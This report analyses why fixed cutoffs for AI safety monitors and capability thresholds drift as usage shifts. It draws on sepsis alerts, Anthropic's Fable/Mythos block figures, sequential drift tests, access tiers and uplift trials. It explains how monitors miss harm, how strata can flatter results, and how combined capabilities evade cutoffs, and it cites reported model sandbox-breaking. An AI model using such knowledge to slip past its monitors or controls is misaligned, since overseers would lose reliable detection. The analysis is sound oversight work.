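Hospitals in 2020 provide the best-documented case of a fixed cutoff under a sudden change of use. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI warning system. They used a cutoff score of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. To compare hospitals, they aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

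| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and alerts rose by 43 per cent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had said there were too many.

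Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14 per cent, not 21. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were more likely to set off alerts than those in hospital before.

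The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been false alarms, like those from the biology researchers, or a correct response to a rise in the number of dangerously ill patients. If the alerts were false, the hospitals needed a higher raw cutoff, but if sepsis had become more common, a higher cutoff would have missed patients who needed help. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had built their procedures around bacterial sepsis rather than COVID-19. The change also varied much more among small hospitals than large ones, so a single new cutoff for all 24 would have suited some badly.

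### Calibration drift

A monitor's probabilities are well calibrated if, among requests it rates at 10 per cent, about 10 per cent turn out to be bad. Calibration drift is the gradual loss of this match. The simplest cause is a change in prevalence, which is also the easiest to correct for because it multiplies the odds that a request is bad by the same factor at every score.

Labelled requests at two scores can show whether only prevalence has changed. Suppose the share of bad requests has risen from 1 to 9 per cent at one score and from 10 to 15 per cent at another. The odds that a request is bad have risen about tenfold at the first score but only 1.6-fold at the second. A change in prevalence alone would have multiplied both odds by the same factor, so the company has to refit the relation between score and probability from fresh labels.

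In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a medical example in which the number of people who are ill and their symptoms both change at once. A flu season changes the number, while a mutation or a partly effective drug changes the symptoms. They doubt that anyone can verify in practice that only one of these changes has happened, and argue that users should instead track whether the model's errors have become significantly worse. One measure they track is the Brier score, which penalises badly calibrated probabilities, so their method can detect calibration drift without identifying its cause.

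### What does "55 per cent fewer blocks" mean?

A count of alerts can reveal little by itself, as Anthropic's published figures show. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable, the version open to everyone, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, a less capable model usually answers the requests these safeguards flag.

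Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. If every block belonged to one of these two fields, the percentages imply the following split per 100 blocks under Fable 5.1.

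| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 75 | 30 | −60% |
| Biology | 25 | 15 | −40% |
| Total | 100 | 45 | −55% |

The overall figure is closer to the cybersecurity figure because about three quarters of the old blocks were in cybersecurity. For a group of users whose blocks were 90 per cent biology, the same changes would reduce blocks by only 42 per cent. Biology's share of all blocks also rises from a quarter to a third, even though the number of biology blocks falls.

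The 55 per cent fall in blocks is a combined figure for Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, and the change may have differed between them. For example, if 10 of every 100 old blocks were in Cowork, blocks there could have doubled to 20 while those in the other two products fell from 90 to 25, and the total would still be 45.

An overall percentage also doesn't show which blocks disappeared. The invented monitor produced 1,095 alerts per million requests, of which 95 were genuine, so a fall of 55 per cent would leave 493. If the monitor still catches all 95 bad requests, false alarms have dropped by 60 per cent, which is a clear improvement. If genuine and false alerts fell in proportion, it now catches only 43 of the 100 bad requests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, which would put it near the first case, but evidence for that would have to come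 from labelled requests, including some that the safeguards let through, rather than from the number of blocks.

The number of blocked requests can fall because the company has changed its rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributed part of the fall to a decision to let users look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop ways to exploit them. Some requests that had counted as bad became acceptable, so the share of requests counted as bad fell without any change in what people asked. Blocks would also fall if security professionals moved to Mythos, which approved organisations can use with fewer restrictions.

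The successive announcements are hard to combine into one series. In June 2026, Fable 5 switched to another model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to SecurityBrief Asia. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85 per cent fewer such switches for biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same percentage for medical and biology questions when Fable 5.1 came out in September. November's further 40 per cent reduction leaves biology blocks at about 9 per cent of their June level if Axios was describing the August improvement, or about 1.4 per cent if it was describing a second improvement of the same size. Both figures assume that sessions, switches and blocks are interchangeable units and that users asked the same things in June and November.

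### Checking every week without inflating false alarms

A company that labels a sample of requests each week can check whether its monitor's errors have grown. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm has that chance every time it is run, so running it weekly on fresh data gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Testing all the data gathered so far inflates the error less, because consecutive tests share most of their data, but it doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of data with a standard bound that should fail at most 10 per cent of the time. With repeated checks, the bound soon failed at least once in more than 10 per cent of the sequences. Dividing the permitted error among the checks restores the guarantee, but each check then needs stronger evidence, so real problems take longer to detect.

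Their own method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. Let U be an upper bound on the model's error rate at launch, Lₜ a lower bound on its average error rate since then, after t labelled cases, and ε the rise that the company is willing to tolerate. The test raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

Suppose a monitor's error rate at launch was 4 per cent, with an upper bound of 5 per cent, and the company tolerates a rise of 2 points. The company raises an alarm once the lower bound on the later error rate passes 7 per cent. If the upper and lower bounds each have a 2.5 per cent chance of ever being wrong, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, whether the company checks once or every hour for ten years. A company with a fixed limit on errors can use that limit instead of U + ε, the upper bound at launch plus the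 tolerated rise.

The tolerance keeps harmless changes from setting off the alarm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits pushed the network's errors past the tolerance consistently, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. A test for any change in the images would also have set off the alarm for blurred digits, which the network could still read well enough.

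Those experiments involved error rates of several per cent, but estimating misbehaviour rates per 100,000 uses takes far more labels. Suppose a company wants an upper bound within 5 per 100,000 of a measured rate of about 15 per 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound the method can use for U, requires about 600 million labelled cases. Bounds that account for the low variance of rare events require far fewer. The usual approximation for a single check requires about 160,000, but it lacks the same guarantee.

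Because Lₜ refers to the average since launch, a long good record can also delay the alarm. If the error rate is 4 per cent for ten months and then jumps to 10, the running average is only 5 per cent two months after the jump and takes five months to reach 6 per cent, even with unlimited data. The company can avoid this by starting a new test every day and acting on the first alarm from any of them, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait until any of them raises one is at least 100 days. Small deteriorations still take longer to detect than large ones. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in the model's error.

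### Getting more from a few labels

People can label only a small fraction of requests, but another AI model can judge many more. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In the simplest version, their estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − judge's rate) on labelled cases

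Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 3.0 per cent of 100,000 unlabelled cases. In 1,000 cases that people have also checked, the judge finds errors in 2.8 per cent and people find them in 2.0 per cent. The judge overstates the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.2 per cent.

The full method multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight, which the company sets from past data. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and prove that the limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, which can delay a genuine alarm. In tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications, the combined method gave more accurate and timely warnings than existing methods that used only labelled or only unlabelled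 data.

The labelled cases must be a random sample of current use. Reviewers who see only flagged requests can measure how many alerts are false, but not how many bad requests the monitor has missed. If 1 in 10,000 requests is bad and the monitor catches 95 per cent of bad requests, reviewers would on average have to read about 200,000 unflagged requests to find one that the monitor missed. A company can find missed requests faster by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff and weighting the results, as it would with tests on rare, risky uses.

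### Cutoffs within a conversation

A monitor can also check a reply while the model is still writing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple monitor that stops at the first step where a safety score falls below a fixed cutoff. They set the cutoff on labelled examples so that the monitor wrongly stops no more than a chosen share of safe replies. With k false alarms among n safe examples and a limit of ε, they choose the strictest cutoff for which

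(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe examples and a limit of 1 per cent, the cutoff may flag at most 9 of them. The calculation adds 1 to both counts, giving 10 out of 1,000, so that the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version holds for nearly every set, but it flags less and usually needs more data.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this fixed cutoff with a more complicated sequential test on step-by-step mathematics and on harmful conversations. Both mostly kept false alarms within the limit. On the mathematics problems, the sequential test caught more wrong answers, but the fixed cutoff raised its alarms sooner, after about half of the steps. The quality of the score mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies with a classifier trained for that kind of text, but less than 80 per cent with a general-purpose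 one.

The guarantee requires that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as live use. It breaks if the kinds of safe reply change, for example because more biology researchers start using the system. A rise in the prevalence of unsafe replies alone doesn't break it, since the limit applies only to safe replies. A single cutoff also doesn't adjust for when a score occurs. In the sepsis evaluation, 13.6 per cent of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert cutoff, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 per cent later. If a monitor's scores also reached the cutoff more often early in a conversation, it would flag a larger share of its checks when people switched to shorter conversations, even if none of those conversations was more dangerous.

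*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that would predict how an AI system will behave, compare the prediction with what happens, attribute any discrepancy to the AI system's data, hardware or model, and restrict the component responsible. The paper supports the proposal with theorems and an illustrative example rather than experiments. The basic version has no component for the mix of users, so it might wrongly attribute the effects of a change in users to the model. The framework allows such a component to be added.

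### When to reset

A company can recalibrate a monitor on fixed dates, after an alarm, or continuously. Fixed dates are easy for outsiders to verify, and a long interval averages out the effects of weekends and school holidays. But a quarterly reset could have come two months too late for the University of Michigan, which switched off its sepsis alerts within a month of its first COVID-19 admission. A cutoff fitted to patients from April 2020 would probably have been wrong again once ordinary surgery resumed.

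A reset triggered by an alarm can be much faster if the company monitors the right quantity. One week after the first COVID-19 case, the number of sepsis alerts had fallen from 921 to 911 a day, but the share of patients with alerts had risen from 9 to 11 per cent. An alarm based on the number of alerts would have missed this early change. The alarm should start a review rather than an automatic reset, because raising the cutoff until the number of alerts looks normal would be a serious mistake if the extra alerts were genuine.

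Continuous resetting reacts fastest, but it can hide a problem that worsens slowly, because the cutoff adapts to it. Suppose a company adjusts its raw cutoff every month so that the monitor flags exactly 1,000 requests per million, the most its reviewers can handle. If bad requests become 10 per cent more common each month, they rise from 100 to about 985 per million in two years, but the number of alerts stays the same. If the company had instead updated the probabilities and kept its cutoff at 1 per cent, the number of alerts would have risen too.

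Resetting the baseline leads to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns of. If a monitor's miss rate for bad requests grows by one percentage point every quarter, a test that tolerates a two-point rise never raises an alarm when it compares each quarter with the previous one. If it compares each quarter with the launch rate instead, it raises an alarm in the third quarter after launch.

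The company can therefore update its probabilities as often as its labels allow, as long as it keeps the launch baseline and the probability cutoff fixed between formal reviews. If it changes the monitor's rules, as Anthropic did for vulnerability research, it should relabel some old requests under the new rules. Otherwise it can't tell how much of any later fall in blocks came from the new rules and how much from a better monitor.

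## Would separate cutoffs for tasks and users work better than one?

A company can avoid some of this correcting and resetting by giving each kind of use its own cutoff. It could also require each kind of use to meet the same cutoff separately, or require a monitor's scores to be accurate in many groups at once. All three approaches need more data than a single cutoff for all uses combined, and none covers every way the mix of uses can change.

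### A cutoff for each kind of use

At launch, the invented service misbehaves 5 times per 100,000 uses in chat, 60 in agentic coding and 200 in biology research. If the company sets each cutoff 10 per cent above the launch rate, the cutoffs are 5.5, 66 and 220. A move from chat to coding can't take the model over any of them, because each task's rate doesn't depend on its share of use. If every rate rises by 20 per cent, the model crosses all three cutoffs, even if enough users have moved to chat to lower the overall rate.

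However, these cutoffs don't hold the aggregate below any fixed value. If cₖ is the cutoff for stratum k, a model within every cutoff can have an aggregate as high as Σₖ wₖ cₖ. That maximum is 13.1 per 100,000 with the launch shares and 26.7 with the shares a year later, so overall misbehaviour could double without triggering a review.

The company can repair this by tying each cutoff to severity. If it will accept an average harm of h per use, it sets cₖ = h / sₖ, where sₖ is again the severity of a misbehaviour in stratum k. Then

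Σₖ wₖ rₖ sₖ ≤ Σₖ wₖ h = h

whatever the shares are. Suppose one misbehaviour does 1 unit of harm in chat, 5 in coding and 50 in biology research, and the company accepts 400 units per 100,000 uses. The cutoffs are then 400, 80 and 8. Chat and coding pass easily, but biology research is 25 times over its cutoff. Total harm can still grow if people use the service more.

### One cutoff for the worst use

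The aggregate rate is a weighted average of the strata's rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the highest rate is below the cutoff, the aggregate is too, whatever the mix of those strata. The company doesn't need to know each stratum's share for this to hold.

Holding every stratum to the old aggregate cutoff of 15 would also be hard, because the company would have to reduce misbehaviour by three quarters in coding and by more than nine tenths in biology research. It might find it easier to stop offering biology research, which is only 1 or 2 per cent of use, even though much of that use may be valuable.

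The highest of many measured rates is also likely to be above its true value by chance. Suppose a service has 20 strata, all with a true rate of 10 misbehaviours per 100,000, and the company tests each one 100,000 times. Any one stratum has about a 5 per cent chance of showing more than 15 misbehaviours, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 63 per cent. Testing each stratum more would reduce these false alarms. The company might instead act only when a measured rate is clearly above 15, but it would then miss more of the strata whose true rate is above 15.

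### Scores that are accurate in every group

A monitor's probabilities can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose that among requests scored at 10 per cent, 2 per cent of biology researchers' requests are bad, compared with 12 per cent of everyone else's. If researchers send a fifth of these requests, the overall figure is 10 per cent. If their share grows to half, the figure falls to 7 per cent and the monitor is no longer calibrated.

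Multicalibration requires the scores to be accurate within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination in predictions such as loan repayment or cancer diagnosis. Write f(x) for the predicted probability that request x is bad, and let y be 1 if it is bad and 0 if not. For every group S on the list and every score v, the requirement is roughly

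| E[ y | f(x) = v, x in S ] − v | ≤ α

where E means the average and α is the permitted error. The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group. To build such a predictor, an analyst looks for a group and a score where the predictions are off by more than α, shifts those predictions to the observed rate, and repeats until no such group is left. Each shift makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process has to end. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any list of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

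If use shifts between separate groups on the list, and behaviour within each group stays the same, the scores remain accurate to within α. A cutoff at a 1 per cent chance of being bad then keeps its meaning. But the guarantee doesn't extend to combinations of groups that the list leaves out. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 10 per cent to four equally common kinds of request, which are actually bad this often:

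| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 15% | 5% |
| Chat | 5% | 15% |

Coding, chat, new users and experienced users all average 10 per cent, so the monitor is perfectly calibrated for each of them. But if coding by new users grows from 25 to 55 per cent of these requests and the other three combinations shrink to 15 per cent each, the true rate rises to 12 per cent. The company could add the four combinations to its list, but calibrating for smaller groups takes more labelled requests. Restricting the list to large groups is also awkward for safety, because the most important group may be tiny.

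### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies separate users mostly by giving them different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. Help Net Security reports that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

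Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides approved security users further.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

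The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a power company's testers still face the usual blocks on biology. Biologists apply through a separate programme. OpenAI also has a separate tier for biology, and applicants use its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to describe their organisation and what they plan to do.

OpenAI has two cybersecurity tiers, Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, with its standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI had trained that model to refuse less, so the gap doesn't come only from filters outside the model.

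With rates this far apart, an average over all users would mostly measure how many of them are in Red. If 1 per cent of such requests came from Red customers and the rest from the public, the average completion rate would be 2.4 per cent. If Red's share rose to 10 per cent, the average would rise to 10.9 per cent, even if neither model changed.

OpenAI has tied its most capable models more closely to Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" and released it to selected Red customers. Blue users get fewer refusals on some weaker models but still face standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same approval unlocks less as the models improve.

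### What the tiers fix, and what they don't

Tiers give the company some control over its deployment mix. If ten million new people sign up for Fable, few of them will be able to use it to write exploits, so growth in the public service adds little to that kind of use. The company also knows who its riskiest users are.

The user caps control total use only loosely. Anthropic's limit of 75 Red Team users applies to each organisation, so 100 organisations could have 7,500. It also doesn't limit how many agents each user runs. CNA reports that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every approved Red customer within weeks, which would increase its use without any change to the tier's rules.

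Moving users between tiers can also lower the misbehaviour rate in both tiers without reducing total misbehaviour. Suppose a public version handles 900,000 chat uses, with 5 misbehaviours per 100,000 uses, and 100,000 coding uses, with 60 per 100,000. Its average is 10.5 per 100,000. A vetted version handles 10,000 uses at a rate of 200 per 100,000. If half of the coding use moves to the vetted version and keeps its rate of 60, the public average falls to 7.9 and the vetted average to 83, but the total is still 125 misbehaviours. Comparisons of tiers over time therefore need to account for users who changed tiers.

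Vetting is based mainly on what applicants have already done. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic accepts evidence such as security certifications, past test reports and public credit for finding a flaw. None of this shows what an applicant will do next year. Suppose a company approves 10,000 people, of whom 10 intend harm, and each year another 0.1 per cent start doing harmful work or have their accounts stolen. After three years there are about 40 dangerous accounts instead of 10, even if the vetting stays equally strict.

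Both companies have some protection against this. Anthropic allows only internal use by default and requires a separate approval for each service that a security firm offers to clients. New Red Team users must belong to the team named in the application, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. To help detect violations, it keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default. But eligible customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep the exemption for now, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so Anthropic has fewer records of what they do.

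OpenAI's approach comes closer to checking purpose at the time of use. Its approved customers must turn on the reduced safeguards, so an employee's ordinary requests can stay under the standard ones. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI has added checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. These checks could catch a tester who moves on to a system outside the agreed scope. They would help less against someone who lies about having permission, since the model seldom has the contract to check the claim against.

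### Thresholds that already depend on the user

Some capability thresholds specify a user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

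Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The two thresholds concern different weapons as well as different users. A score from a model working alone can't show whether it has reached either one. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. To decide from these scores whether the model has reached CB-1, someone has to judge what a science graduate could do with its help.

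Even experts in the same field can disagree about how much a model helps them. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (3) and a third gave it 0, so the average of 2 would match none of their ratings.

### Novices in a laboratory and experts on paper

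Researchers measure uplift, the help a model adds, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards.

The largest published trial of laboratory work by novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2 per cent of the group with models completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

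This is weak evidence that models don't help. The figures represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the uncertainty on the difference is roughly 7 percentage points either way. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company with a cutoff at twofold uplift for novices couldn't have told from these results whether the models exceeded it. The models tested also dated from mid-2025.

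In Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to write a report on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

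These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, because the novices had to make something work in a lab, while the expert teams wrote reports. The novice trial also had a randomly chosen comparison group, but the figures for Mythos 5.2 depend on what participants and graders thought would have happened without the model. People may overestimate how much they needed a tool they have just used for 16 hours.

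Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants to know what result would have triggered CB-2. This complaint is hard to answer, because a cutoff without a stated value leaves the company to decide, after seeing the results, whether the cutoff has been met. He also doubts that such exercises will reveal in advance when someone learns to work around the models' weaknesses.

### Why an average uplift doesn't carry over

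Suppose a project needs a good design and then successful laboratory work, and a model helps only with the design.

| | Design, without → with model | Laboratory work | Whole project, without → with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% → 80% | 5% | 0.5% → 4% |
| Expert | 60% → 90% | 70% | 42% → 63% |

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by eight but adds only 3.5 percentage points. It multiplies the expert's chance by only 1.5 but adds 21 points. In a trial with nine novices for every expert, the average gain would be 5.25 points, which matches neither group's gain. If experts later made up half of the users, the average would rise to 12.25 points, even if the model's effect on each group stayed the same.

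Users also differ in how well they notice a model's mistakes. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others kept them in their work. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Uplift measured with experts may therefore greatly overstate the uplift for novices, who could even do worse with a confident but mistaken assistant than with none.

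The gap can also be small. In another exercise with Mythos 5.1, biologists and skilled language model users worked together to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to measure the gap, but the result suggests that a model can make up for some missing expertise when the user already has a doctorate in a nearby field. It provides little evidence about undergraduates.

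### How many tests do separate cutoffs need?

Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that a misbehaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

or about 30,000 tests without a single failure.

If the company makes a separate decision for each of 20 strata, and all 20 are just above the limit, it has a 64 per cent chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of error equally among the strata, leaving 0.25 per cent for each decision. Since −ln 0.0025 is about 6, each stratum then needs about 60,000 tests. The total is 1.2 million, 40 times as many as for a single aggregate rate.

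A cutoff on the worst stratum needs only half as many tests. If the company releases the model only when all 20 strata pass, a dangerous stratum can cause harm only if it passes its own test. With 30,000 tests per stratum, that happens at most 5 per cent of the time, so no further correction is necessary and the total is 600,000 tests.

Requiring zero failures can reject safe models, however. Even if every stratum had a true failure rate of one in a million, 100 times lower than the limit, 1.2 million tests would produce no failures only about 30 per cent of the time. A company would do better to run more tests and allow a few failures in each stratum. If the tests come from real traffic, this would be slow for rare uses, because a stratum with 1 per cent of use supplies 60,000 cases only after 6 million uses.

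### Borrowing data from other strata

Partial pooling reduces the number of tests by combining each stratum's own results with those of the others. In a simple version, the estimate for stratum k is

(yₖ + m × r̄) / (nₖ + m)

where yₖ is the number of misbehaviours in nₖ tests, r̄ is the overall rate, and m sets how strongly the estimate leans on that rate. An analyst chooses a large m if the strata seem alike and a small one if they differ a lot.

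Suppose r̄ is 10 per 100,000 and m is 20,000. A stratum with 2 misbehaviours in 5,000 tests has a raw rate of 40 per 100,000, but its pooled estimate is (2 + 2) / 25,000, or 16 per 100,000. A stratum with 200 misbehaviours in 500,000 tests has the same raw rate, but its pooled estimate stays close to it, at 38.8 per 100,000, because the stratum has much more data.

The drawback is that a small stratum with an unusually high rate appears closer to average than it is. For a stratum with 5,000 tests and a cutoff of 20 per 100,000, the two methods compare as follows.

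| True rate of the stratum | Chance that the raw rate exceeds 20 | Chance that the pooled estimate exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 (safe) | 9% | 0.2% |
| 40 per 100,000 (dangerous) | 59% | 14% |

Pooling removes nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the real ones. It suits a company that wants a good overall picture of 20 similar uses, but not a company looking for the dangerous exception. The method assumes that, before testing, nobody had a reason to expect one use to be worse than another. That assumption is false for biology research and chat. A company could pool several kinds of coding and leave biology out.

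A company that can't run 1.2 million tests could also set fewer cutoffs. It could give separate cutoffs to the five uses in which one failure would do the most harm, and track the rest with an aggregate. The five would need about 46,000 tests each, or 230,000 in all.

### Can a company choose strata that flatter it?

Whoever draws the boundaries has some control over the result. In an earlier example, merging coding with chat hid the risk of coding, but splitting a stratum can hide a problem too. Suppose a company must act if the misbehaviour rate in coding is significantly above 40 per 100,000. If it finds 60 misbehaviours in 100,000 tests, the result is clearly significant. But if it splits coding into 20 programming languages, each with 5,000 tests and 3 misbehaviours, no single result is significant, because a language exactly at the cutoff would show 3 or more about a third of the time.

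The company gains nothing from splitting if it has to prove safety instead. Suppose it must be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 100 per 100,000. Coding as a whole passes, with an upper limit of about 74, but each of the 20 languages has an upper limit of 155 and fails until the company runs more tests. The company still has a reason to merge strata, so an outside body should approve the boundaries before anyone sees the results. Multicalibration also leaves less room to choose boundaries, since its list of groups can include coding as a whole, each language and each type of customer together.

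### Capabilities that are dangerous in combination

When an attack needs several skills, a model can be below the cutoff for each one and still be dangerous. Suppose an attack has two independent steps, and the company sets a cutoff of 70 per cent success on each. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time at each step crosses neither cutoff but completes the attack 36 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at one step and 5 per cent at the other crosses a cutoff but completes the attack only 4 per cent of the time.

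Evaluators can test the whole attack as a stratum of its own. The long virology tasks do this for acquiring a pathogen, and CB-2 refers to the entire path from design to use. But evaluators have to think of the combination first, and twenty strata form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Bounding the failure rate of every pair at 1 in 10,000, with the same correction for multiple tests, would take almost 16 million cases. People can also split a project between accounts or companies, so that no single provider sees the combination.

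Another response is to limit what a system can access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, propose controls on three things outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances (the resources through which it can affect the world) and its permissions. A company would ask whether a system needs each tool for its task, grant only the permissions the task requires, and check whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For example, an agent that designs proteins would be unable to order DNA.

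Stix and colleagues explicitly do not address how capabilities combine or where thresholds should be. Their controls can therefore work against combinations that nobody has tested, as long as the harm requires the missing tool. They are less useful when a person can supply the missing step. For example, someone with a protein design from one system can order the DNA without using AI.

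## How do company policies and laws handle cutoffs that go out of date?

Company policies mostly let the company decide when to revise a cutoff, while laws tend to set a schedule or list events that require a new assessment. The best-documented company example is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic has reworded several times. In November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, one day after saying that its newest model had not.

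### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company adopted voluntarily in September 2023 to address catastrophic risks. Anthropic worries about automated AI research because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive much sooner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined AI progress as dramatically accelerated if one year brought as much progress as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic put the average increase at about 35-fold a year, so two average years' progress in one year meant an increase of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 = 1,225).

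Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, still referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic revised the policy with what it called a clearer definition and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has several conditions:

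- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
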